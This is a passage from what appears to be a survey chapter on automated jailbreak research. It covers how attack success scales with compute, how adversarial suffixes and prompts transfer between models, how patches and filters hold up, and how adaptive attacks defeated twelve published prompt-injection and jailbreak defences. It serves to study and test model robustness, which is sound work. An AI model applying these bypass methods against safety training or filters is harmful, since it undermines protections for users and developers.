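*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that b isn't constant. In Biroli's model, log p roughly follows a bell curve across requests, so extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law implies. The exponent b then rises with the budget, and a forecast from a small test underestimates success at a large budget, as Hughes and colleagues observed. Biroli fitted five numbers per model to at most 100 variations and used them to predict results at 10,000. Most of his experiments added random noise to the embeddings of open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so there is less evidence for ordinary text changes and larger models.

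Biroli also separates the number of variations from the number of replies to each one. Suppose half of all variations succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. One reply to each of ten variations gives at least one success 65% of the time, while ten replies to a single variation do so only 45% of the time, because that variation may be one that never succeeds. But a new reply can take less compute than a new variation, since the software has already processed the prompt. Biroli finds that more than one reply per variation can use compute more efficiently, although earlier work favoured exactly one.

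### Comparisons under common rules

Before HarmBench, researchers used at least nine different test setups. HarmBench found that changing only the reply length could shift phrase-matching success rates by up to 30 percentage points. It fixed the length at 512 tokens and tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences with the same requests and judges. Every method did badly on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one method. However, the methods had very different budgets, since they ranged from sending the plain request to running greedy coordinate gradient.

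Boreiko and colleagues addressed this by reporting the operations each attack used. They ran five attacks on 300 HarmBench requests and gave every model the same safety-oriented system prompt. These are some of the success rates without their n-gram limit on inputs:

| Target model | Random search with template | Greedy coordinate gradient | AutoDAN | BEAST | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82% | 36% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
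| Llama 3.2 1B | 95% | 1% | 3% | 14% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94% | 32% | 61% | 10% | 27% |
| Vicuna 13B | 98% | 70% | 67% | 32% | 19% |

Random search ranked first on all ten models, but the order of the other methods depended on the target model. Greedy coordinate gradient did much better than BEAST on Llama 2 but much worse on Llama 3.2 1B.

Boreiko and colleagues found that greedy coordinate gradient beat PAIR on Vicuna 13B by 70% to 19%, whereas Chao and colleagues found PAIR ahead by 88% to 56%. The two studies used different judges, requests, system prompts and reply lengths. Boreiko and colleagues also ran 20 PAIR streams instead of 30, and stopped each search when Mixtral gave a reply a score of 5, even if the final judge then rejected it. Neither study shows how much each difference contributed. The claim that PAIR beats greedy coordinate gradient on Vicuna therefore holds only for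 a particular setup.

A larger budget doesn't guarantee a higher reported success rate. Tan and colleagues ran greedy coordinate gradient on Llama 3.2 1B with only 8% of the usual number of candidates. It succeeded on 69% of requests when scored by phrase matching and 40% when judged by GPT-4o. Boreiko and colleagues used the full budget on the same model and measured 1%, evidently because their harder test conditions mattered more than the extra compute.

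Limbach and colleagues limited each attack to 512 full replies from the target per request. They also ran PAIR with its standard, smaller budget. On 60 requests, with StrongREJECT as the judge, the success rates were:

| Target model | Greedy coordinate gradient | Best-of-N | PAIR, standard budget | PAIR, 512 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 45% | 40% | 68% |
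| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 73% | 19% | 33% |

The ranking of the methods changed with both the model and the budget. Best-of-N was 35 points behind greedy coordinate gradient on Qwen2.5 7B but 20 points ahead on Llama 3 8B. On Qwen2.5 32B, PAIR at its standard budget was five points behind Best-of-N, but with 512 replies it was ahead. The five-point gap is only three requests, but both reversals also appeared on 40 other requests.

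This limit doesn't equalise compute, because it leaves out the attacker model's computation and the forward passes that score candidates. A limit on iterations doesn't equalise it either, because an iteration involves different work in each method. Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, gave three methods 500 iterations for each of 18 goals on Llama 3.1 8B. GPTFuzzer was the most cost-effective, and AttnGCG, a variant of greedy coordinate gradient, was largely ineffective. These results don't compare the methods at equal compute, and 18 goals are too few to detect small differences.

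The judge can also change how methods rank. Best-of-N fell from first to last after *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for the judge's false positives. Even when methods use exactly the same number of operations, the ranking applies only to the task tested. Random search, for example, did badly on the random-token task in *Claudini*.

### When a defence only raises the cost

Boreiko and colleagues also measured how two perplexity filters affected random search on Llama 2 7B. Each search took the filter into account:

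| Filter | Attack success rate | Median operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| n-gram perplexity | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Perplexity from Llama 2 itself | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The two filters reduced success equally, but getting past the second took 4.5 times as many operations. A tester who stopped every run at 10¹⁷ operations would have cut off at least half of the runs against the second filter and might have concluded that it was much stronger than the first.

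Making a search more expensive can still help protect a model against an attacker with little money. But if the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the final rate depends on the budget as much as on the model. Plotting success rate against cost shows whether it was still rising.

### Spreading the cost of one input

A universal input is expensive to find and cheap to reuse. If the search costs S, the tester uses the input on R requests and each use costs c, the cost per request is

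S / R + c.

Under the assumptions above, a 500-step search for one suffix on 25 requests, like that of Zou and colleagues, takes at most about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, the same number as 25 separate searches. If the tester then uses the suffix on 100 new requests, the average falls to 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per request, a fifth of what a separate search takes. With 10,000 requests in total, it falls to about 9 × 10¹⁴.

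The computation used to train an attacker is spread over its later uses in the same way. Limbach and colleagues also cut the operations per prompt by about 76% compared with an earlier diffusion attacker, by having their attacker generate 32 tokens instead of 64 and use fewer steps. If the target changes enough that the old input or attacker stops working, the tester has to search or train again.

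One suffix that works on 10,000 requests may reveal only one weakness, so a search can have a low cost per request but a high cost per distinct weakness.

### What a cost report must state

Some of the work behind an attack happens before the measured run begins. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack with zero operations. Chao and colleagues found that ten popular human-written templates, used without any search, had an average success rate of 56% on Vicuna, the same as greedy coordinate gradient. AutoDAN and random search with a template also rely on earlier human work that doesn't appear in their operation counts.

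A report on the cost of a search should therefore state:

- what the tester could access, and what counts as one query
- how many candidates the target scored, how many it answered in full and how many replies the judge read
- the sizes of the target, attacker and judge models, the tokens each processed and the total operations
- the hardware, peak memory and running time, with any fees and the date of the prices
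- the maximum budget and the stopping rule, with failed runs included in the average cost
- the success rate at several budgets, and whether it was still rising at the end
- the requests, system prompt, reply length, sampling settings and judge
- the source of any templates or starting suffixes, and the cost of tuning or training before the run
- the number of distinct failures that people confirmed, the rule for telling them apart and the hours spent on review

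## Testing whether found inputs work on other models

A search finds an input on one model, called the source model here, and a tester may then want to know whether other models fail too. Several things can carry over:

- **The exact string.** The tester copies the input into another model unchanged. "Transfer" usually means this.
- **The strategy.** Suppose an attacker model gets "Purple kettles sing" from one model by asking for the forecast as a nonsense poem. Another model may ignore that particular prompt but respond to a differently worded request for a poem.
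- **The algorithm.** The tester runs the same search on the new model and gets new strings. The optimiser that a coding agent developed in *Claudini* worked on Meta-SecAlign, for example, but only by searching again with that model's weights.

String transfer matters most to a tester who can't get the target's weights, because the tester can run the compute-intensive search on an open model and then send the target only a few finished inputs. Attackers can do the same. This is a problem for a developer whose product is built on an open model, because anyone can search the original model, or other models built on it, without sending the product any queries the developer could notice.

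### The original transfer results

When Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient in 2023, transfer was their most surprising result. They optimised two suffixes on Vicuna 7B and 13B and a third on those models plus two Guanaco models, using 25 requests each time. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests. Their summary gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The detailed results show a large gap between the two OpenAI models:

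| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request plus "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
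| Any of these four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The highest figures are in the bottom row, where each request gets up to four attempts. For PaLM-2, the researchers also sampled eight replies to each input and counted a success if any of them complied, so its 66% is based on up to 32 replies per request. None of the three original suffixes alone got above 48% on any of these models.

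Extra suffixes also helped less than their separate success rates would suggest. If the suffixes had succeeded independently on GPT-4, at least one would have worked on 65% of requests, even if the weaker Vicuna suffix never worked. At least one actually worked on 46.9%, so the suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. Joining them into one long suffix raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the request and asked for clarification.

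Zou and colleagues suggest that the rate on GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Image attacks are known to transfer well between a model and its copies. If so, the results overstate how well suffixes transfer between unrelated models. Claude 2's low rate is also hard to interpret. Its chat interface appeared to filter requests before they reached the model, so the filter may have caused some of the failures.

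### PAIR prompts compared with suffixes

Chao and colleagues took the inputs that had worked on one model and tried them on others, with Llama Guard as the judge:

| Method and source model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, from Vicuna 13B | 52% | 27% | 25% | 1% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, from Vicuna 13B | 57% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| PAIR, from GPT-4 | 65% | – | 44% | 2% |

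No row exceeded 2% on either of the two Claude models they tested.

These are percentages of the inputs that worked on the source model. On Vicuna, PAIR's prompts worked for 88 of the 100 requests and the suffixes for 56. The same PAIR prompts worked on GPT-4 for about 24 of the 100 requests, and the suffixes for about 2. On GPT-3.5 the suffixes have the higher percentage, but PAIR's prompts still worked for more requests, about 46 compared with 32.

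The 4% on GPT-4 is far below the 34.5% that Zou and colleagues measured for a single suffix. Chao and colleagues optimised each suffix for one request on one model, so each was less likely to work on other models. They also tested a later version of GPT-4, and OpenAI already knew about these suffixes before they were published.

Chao and colleagues credit PAIR's advantage to its readable prompts. This is plausible, since a role-play scenario means much the same thing to any capable model, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The prompts PAIR found by searching against GPT-4 also transferred better than those it found against Vicuna. Searching against a more robust model may produce stronger prompts, or the requests GPT-4 complied with may have been easier.

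### The challenge to reliable transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open models. In the title, "universal" describes suffixes that work on many models, not on many requests. They repeated the setup of Zou and colleagues, optimising three suffixes for each set of source models, for up to 24 hours per search. They subtracted the success rate without the suffix from the rate with it, so that requests a model already answered didn't count as transfer.

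The suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco worked to some extent on MPT-7B, and those optimised on Vicuna alone worked on Guanaco 7B. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average gain was zero. Suffixes didn't transfer between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in either direction. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Meade and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers trained the models to refuse. The developers of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling used preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements of which of two replies is better. Developers of the more vulnerable models used only fine-tuning on example replies. For comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B to imitate the replies of the finished chat model. Without an attack, the resulting model gave harmful replies to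 only 0.2% of requests across five test sets. But suffixes optimised on it succeeded within the first few steps, while the chat model was slow and difficult to break. A model can therefore share a robust model's base and learn to imitate its refusals without becoming similarly robust.

The experiments don't show whether preference optimisation itself caused the difference, because Llama 2 and Gemma also come from large companies that may have done more safety training of every kind. The search also worked poorly on these models. On Llama 2 13B, suffixes optimised directly on the model raised the success rate by an average of only four percentage points, and a suffix that barely works on its source model gives little evidence about transfer. Meade and colleagues accept that transferable suffixes for these models may exist, but claim that greedy coordinate gradient doesn't find them reliably.

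Starling looks much less robust in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which lists a 74.5% success rate on it for suffixes that HarmBench optimised on several models to make them transfer. Liu, Xie and colleagues used a different judge and didn't subtract the success rate of plain requests, so some of the 74.5% may be requests that Starling answers without a suffix. Meade and colleagues also cut replies off after 64 tokens, which could hide harmful content that comes later.

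### Searching with transfer in mind

The simplest way to improve transfer is to optimise on several source models. Adding Guanaco as a source model raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and on GPT-3.5 from 34.3% to 47.4%, though it lowered the rate on GPT-4. Stopping earlier can also help. In one run by Zou and colleagues, transfer to closed models improved during the first half of the search, then got worse as the suffix began to overfit to the source models, even though its loss on them kept falling slowly. A tester should therefore save suffixes throughout the run and choose among them by testing on a separate open model.

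Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, trained the source model to imitate the target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the source model's refusals, they mixed in 5,120 refusals it had written. The target never received a harmful request during this stage. They tested three pairs of open models from different families, including one with Gemma 2 27B as the target and Qwen2.5 14B as the source. In all three pairs, suffixes optimised on the retrained source worked better on the target than suffixes optimised on the original source.

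Suffix transfer learning uses the found string only as a starting point. DeGCG, the method of Liu and colleagues, first searches on one model for a suffix that produces just the first word of an agreeing reply, such as "Sure". It then continues the search on the target model, aiming for the full opening of the reply. This requires the target's weights, so a tester who can only send text cannot use the method.

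The gains on Llama 2 7B were modest. With 500 steps in total, greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on 19.5% of new requests. Running the first stage on another model raised this to between 25% and 30%, while running both stages on Llama 2 raised it to 39.0%. When the first stage used another model and the ordinary full target instead of one word, success rates were between 12.6% and 23.9%, hardly better than starting from scratch. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from targeting the first word separately, with little from using another model.

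### Why inputs transfer

An early hypothesis about why triggers work on other models came from work on GPT-2. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that the model's internal representation of a gibberish trigger was close to its representation of the text the trigger was meant to produce. The model may therefore process the gibberish as if it were meaningful text. If other models represent the gibberish similarly, it would affect them too.

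Angell and colleagues tested the role of similar representations on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours according to each model's activations. If G_A and G_B are the sets of neighbour pairs for the two models, their similarity is

|G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|.

If the models share 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The two models' activations don't need to be the same size, and using harmless prompts keeps refusals from affecting the result.

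They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, sampled ten replies to each, and used the average judge score as the prompt's strength on that model. For each pair of models, they tested how well a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor for very similar models, but ranged from good to poor for dissimilar ones. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

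The prompts came from a fixed collection of 33 jailbreak strategies, so this evidence applies mostly to strategies and less to suffixes optimised on a particular model. It is also only a correlation, which is why the imitation experiment matters. Training Qwen2.5 14B on Gemma's replies raised the similarity between the two models from 0.28 to 0.42 (from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours in 100), and transfer improved.

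But besides changing the retrained model's representations, imitation also teaches it the target model's style, including how the target model tends to start a reply. Angell and colleagues used the retrained model's own answers as the search's target text, so the search was probably aiming at replies that came more naturally to the target model. *AdvPrefix* showed for Llama 3 that a more natural target text can raise success by itself. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that shared training data helps transfer, as Zou and colleagues suspected for Vicuna, than for any particular internal cause.

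In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how suffixes affect attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. They optimised 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

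When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens just before the reply, nearly all the attacks that had worked failed. Most still failed when the researchers started the reply with agreeing words, so the suffix does more than produce the first few words. Copying the attention output at those template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one usually made it work.

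In successful attacks, the suffix dominated the information reaching the last template token, and the harmful request contributed very little. Suffixes that worked on more requests dominated more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the most informative layer. The pattern also held among attempts that ended in refusal, so it isn't just a side effect of the model complying.

This explains why one suffix can work on many requests to the same model. Ben-Tov and colleagues found similar patterns on Qwen2.5, but they searched for separate suffixes there and didn't test any suffix from one model on another. Every chat model has template tokens before its reply, so a suffix that dominates them in one model might do so in another, though this is still a guess. A direct test would check whether the suffixes that dominate most strongly on Gemma also transfer best to other models.

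### Results on newer models

On recent models, readable prompts and trained attackers transfer much better than gibberish suffixes. AmpleGCG, the generator trained on found suffixes, had low success rates on the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Those models date from 2024, so these results are indirect evidence about models from 2025 and 2026, but they give little reason to expect old suffixes to work on the newer models.

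Exact strings can still transfer if they are readable. The fixed prompts from AutoRISE, for example, worked 28% of the time on models that weren't closely related to those used in the search.

The highest rate comes from transferring a trained attacker. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach and colleagues trained their diffusion attacker on Qwen2.5 32B and then used it on GLM-5.3-Flash, a 2026 reasoning model they could access only through an interface with its own content filter. With 128 attempts per request, the attacker succeeded on 92.5% of requests. An attacker trained on GLM succeeded on 85.0%, and the untrained version succeeded on 27.5%. The researchers think training on Qwen worked so well because Qwen is easier to break, which gave the attacker more successes to learn from. However, the two trained attackers differ by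 only three requests in 40, so they may be equally good.

The judge's errors inflate these rates somewhat, but Limbach and colleagues report that success on GLM stayed high after they used human labels to correct for those errors. The attacker wrote new prompts for each request, so the result applies to its strategy rather than to specific strings.

Their attackers trained on one robust model worked on other robust models but did worse on weakly protected ones. Those trained on weakly protected models were ineffective against robust models. To learn about a well-protected target, a tester is therefore better off searching on a well-protected source, provided the search can succeed there.

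### Running a transfer test

A transfer test needs at least three groups of models. The tester searches for inputs on the first group, uses the second to choose which inputs to keep, and tries the chosen inputs on the third. If the tester chooses inputs by their results on the third group, the test becomes a small search on those models, and the success rate no longer measures transfer alone.

1. Check that each input works on its source model when sent as ordinary text through the chat template. Other models split text into different tokens, so only the text can transfer.
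2. Fix the inputs, the requests and the judge before querying any target.
3. Send each target the plain request, the request with a random suffix of the same length, and the request with the found suffix. If the search started from a human-written template, test that template alone too.
4. Sample the same number of replies, such as ten, for every version, and have the judge score them all.
5. Count how many requests succeed only with the found suffix and how many succeed only without it. The difference, divided by the number of requests, is the suffix's effect.
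6. Report each suffix and each target separately, grouped by model family, along with the number of inputs that worked on the source.

The suffix and the control need the same number of replies because a plain request that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in ten replies 40% of the time. A suffix sampled ten times would therefore score higher than a control sampled once, even if the suffix had no effect. The control also helps detect a bad judge, as it did for phrase matching in tests by Cakar and colleagues.

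Negative effects should stay in the average. Meade and colleagues set them to zero before averaging, which makes noise look like a small improvement. If a useless suffix appears to help by four points on half the models and hurt by four on the rest, the reported average would be two points instead of zero.

Grouping results by model family prevents closely related models from dominating them. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna 7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, so success on five Vicuna models would be little more informative than success on one. Developers who build on an open model should include its original chat version and several other models built on the same base in their tests, since an attacker could search on any of these.

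Developers of closed models can change them without notice, add filters or block published strings. Testers should therefore record the date and model version, and use newly found inputs instead of published ones.

### When nothing transfers

A successful transfer proves that the target has a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it has none, because the test covers only a few inputs that a search chose for a different model. If a suffix fails on all 100 randomly chosen requests, its true success rate on similar requests is probably below 3%. That limit applies only to the suffix tested, not to the other 10⁹⁰ or so possible suffixes.

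A model can resist inputs found on other models and still be vulnerable to direct search. When Chao and colleagues tested inputs found on other models against Llama 2 7B, at most 2% worked. Andriushchenko and colleagues searched directly on Llama 2 7B and succeeded on every request they tried.

An input that fails on another model may succeed after a small change. After testing their suffixes on GPT-3.5, Zou and colleagues had one researcher spend up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request. Nearly all of them then succeeded, so most of these failures had depended on the request's wording.

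If none of the inputs work on the target, the tester should first try them on a model known to be vulnerable, such as a larger version of the source model. If they fail there too, they were probably too specific to the source, and the tester has learned almost nothing about the target. If they work there, the tester should next run a search that queries the target itself, using PAIR or a trained attacker if only the target's replies are available. A developer who has the target's weights should run that direct search whatever the result of the transfer test.

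## What patching the found inputs achieves

After a successful search, developers usually patch the model by training it to refuse the inputs found, or by training a filter to block them. They then confirm that those inputs no longer work. The next search runs on the patched model to find inputs that the patch missed.

### The argument against relying on patches

Let F(M) be the set of all permitted inputs that make model M fail. A search finds a small set D of them, and the developer uses D to produce a patched model M′. The developer can check that

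D ∩ F(M′) = ∅,

which means that none of the found inputs still work. This check doesn't reveal how many other members of F(M) still work on M′. F(M′) may even contain new failures, because training on a few inputs changes the model's behaviour on many others.

The argument that patching achieves little has three premises:

1. D is a tiny part of F(M).
2. The patch removes few failures outside D.
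3. A search can find the remaining failures at a cost that someone will pay.

There is little doubt that D is tiny. If only one in 10²⁴ of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes works, there are still 10⁶⁶ working suffixes. But how far a patch generalises beyond D, and how much the next search costs, are empirical questions. Two success rates help to answer them:

static rate = P(x ∈ F(M′)), where x comes from a search on the old model M,

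adaptive rate = P(x ∈ F(M′)), where x comes from a search on the patched model M′.

A low static rate on inputs the developer left out of the patch shows that the patch covers the kind of input the old search produced. Only the adaptive rate shows whether a search can get around the patch.

### How far refusals generalise

Refusal training is itself a large patch, because developers train on examples of harmful requests and hope the model will also refuse other versions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested this by having GPT-3.5 reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the reworded ones. A single rewording was enough for 57%, so the extra attempts explain only part of the increase. The compliance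 rate of R2D2, the model trained to resist greedy coordinate gradient, rose from 23% to 98%.

Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well, with a 61% success rate on GPT-4o. This may be because the refusal data contains more requests about the future, or because models treat questions about history as less harmful. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports the same weakness in models that also handle images, and attributes it to refusal examples written mostly in the present tense.

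Andriushchenko and Flammarion then patched GPT-3.5. They trained it to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation, and tested it on the other 50 requests:

| Share of refusals in the training data | Success of past-tense requests | Refusals of harmless requests on similar topics |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
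| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The patch generalised to the test requests, none of which were in the training data, so a strong version of the second premise is false. But the test used the same kind of rewording as the training. The patches that stopped nearly every attack also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Including more ordinary conversations in the training data might reduce these refusals.

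The study also compared an old attack with the new one on two generations of OpenAI models. Suffixes that greedy coordinate gradient had found on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 1% to GPT-4o. With the same judge, requests reworded in the past tense succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 65% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o was therefore much more resistant than GPT-3.5 to the old attack but not to the new one. Part of the old attack's drop may come from Vicuna's similarity to GPT-3.5 rather than from OpenAI's safety training.

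### Rapid response

The best evidence for patching comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They accept that attackers will find new jailbreaks and try to block each family of attacks as soon as one example appears. Their strongest method works like this:

1. Collect one successful jailbreak from each known attack strategy.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests.
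3. Train an input filter on these imitations and an equal number of ordinary prompts.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that the system refuses as many ordinary prompts as before.

The researchers tested this on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. They used six attack strategies, including PAIR, encoded requests and conversations that gradually approach a forbidden topic. They trained and tested the filter on different requests. The average success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks from the same strategies, and by 93.6% on variants that the filter had not trained on.

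When the filter trained on the original examples alone, attacks from the two test sets combined succeeded 12% of the time, but adding 1,000 imitations per strategy cut this to about 1.3%. A simpler method had a language model use the same examples to write text-matching rules for the filter. It also cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants.

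The variants still closely resembled the training attacks. For example, one used a different cipher and another used a longer version of the same prompt. The benchmark did not include a new strategy, and the test sets did not come from a search adapted to the trained filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the method works may find strategies that exploit it. The filter was also trained on prompts from the dataset used to measure refusals, which may partly explain the low refusal rate on ordinary prompts.

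Rapid response also requires the developer to notice the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify harmful replies after the system has sent them. The method is therefore better suited to harms that require many successful requests than to harms that a single reply could cause.

### How patches affect the cost of an attack

Patching can help without removing every failure, because it can make the remaining ones harder to find. If an attacker draws inputs at random from a fixed source and a patch blocks a share g of those that used to work, the expected number of attempts per success grows by a factor of

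1 / (1 − g).

Blocking half of the working inputs only doubles the cost, while blocking 99.6% multiplies it by 250.

This calculation assumes the attacker keeps using the same source. Suppose an attacker has ten strategies that each work 10% of the time, and a patch makes six of them 240 times less likely to work. An attacker who keeps choosing among all ten at random now needs about 25 attempts per success instead of 10. An attacker who notices which strategies still work will use only those and need 10 again. The benefit depends mainly on whether the patch leaves any strategy untouched.

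Blocking published prompts is useful because it forces attackers who can only copy them to find another source. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, concludes that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers for this reason, even though its attacks got past every detector it tested.

### Perplexity filters and fluent attacks

Greedy coordinate gradient usually produces gibberish, so an obvious defence is to reject prompts with high perplexity. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested this soon after the attack was published, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. One filter measured the perplexity of the whole prompt, and another measured each stretch of ten tokens so that a long normal request couldn't hide a short strange suffix. The researchers set both thresholds just high enough to let through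 every plain request in a standard set of harmful prompts.

The filters caught essentially all the suffixes on five open models, but the version that measured short stretches of text also rejected about 9% of ordinary instructions, which would be too many for most products. Jain and colleagues suggest sending suspicious prompts for further checks instead of rejecting them.

They also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and changed the search to minimise

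(1 − α) × token-forcing loss + α × log-perplexity of the input.

With α = 0.1, the 20-token suffixes nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the stricter one, and the attack worked hardly better than sending the plain request. Ten-token suffixes did better. They succeeded 52% of the time before filtering, and 32% of them passed the stricter filter. Jain and colleagues concluded that the search algorithms of the time had trouble finding suffixes that both made the attack succeed and passed the filter. They left open whether better algorithms could do so.

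The 2023 evidence that attackers couldn't adapt to the perplexity filter was evidence about greedy coordinate gradient, and better algorithms soon got past the filter. AutoDAN and PAIR appeared within weeks and wrote readable prompts from the start. Boreiko and colleagues later found that even random search lost little effectiveness when its inputs had to pass their n-gram filter. The perplexity filter was a good patch for one algorithm's output, and it gave researchers a reason to develop searches whose prompts it wouldn't catch.

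### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested whether this pattern held for a wide range of newer defences. They took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers, and chose an attack suited to each. They used four kinds of attack:

- **Gradient-guided search** was greedy coordinate gradient, which they used against only one defence.
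- **Reinforcement learning** trained an attacker model that could read the description of the defence. It revised each attempt over five rounds and learned from 32 separate sessions per test case.
- **Evolutionary search** used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts, and kept a varied pool of candidates with MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind *Rainbow Teaming*. Another model read the target's output and scored each attempt from 1 to 10.
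- **Human testers** competed for $20,000 in prizes.

These are the highest success rates that the study highlights for automated attacks on each defence:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
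| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful replies | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detects attacks with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detects attacks with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Detects attacks with a commercial filter | Above 90% |
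| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

Static tests can be very misleading, as the results for Meta-SecAlign show. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email and calendars, succeeded against it only 2% of the time. Evolutionary search raised this to 96%, and the coding agent in *Claudini* later reached 100% with token suffixes on a different task. Against MELON, the search reached 76% without information about how the defence worked and 95% with it, so secrecy gave only a little protection.

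The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because they come from different benchmarks and target models. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text. These designs work only for tasks that the agent can plan in advance, but injected text can't change the plan, so most of the attacks would certainly have failed. The study therefore provides strong evidence against defences that depend on a model recognising an attack, but almost none about defences that make the attacker's action impossible.

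The comparison on Gemini 2.5 Pro also shows how much each defence raised the cost of an attack and how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries per successful search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
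| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both stopped the fixed attack completely, but PIGuard was much harder for the search to beat. The median number of queries understates PIGuard's effect because it leaves out failed searches. If every failed search used the full budget of 800 queries and the successful ones averaged about 46, then each success against PIGuard took roughly 370 queries, including those spent on failed searches, compared with 13 without a defence. However, the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard.

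The human testers collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios that they shared with the automated search. The search, which ran only once per scenario, succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. This suggests that a large part of the testers' advantage came from the variety among them, and that several independent searches might find much of what a single one misses.

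Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson from work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Generating new attacks throughout training did help, and the next section covers that approach.

### Tests from 2026

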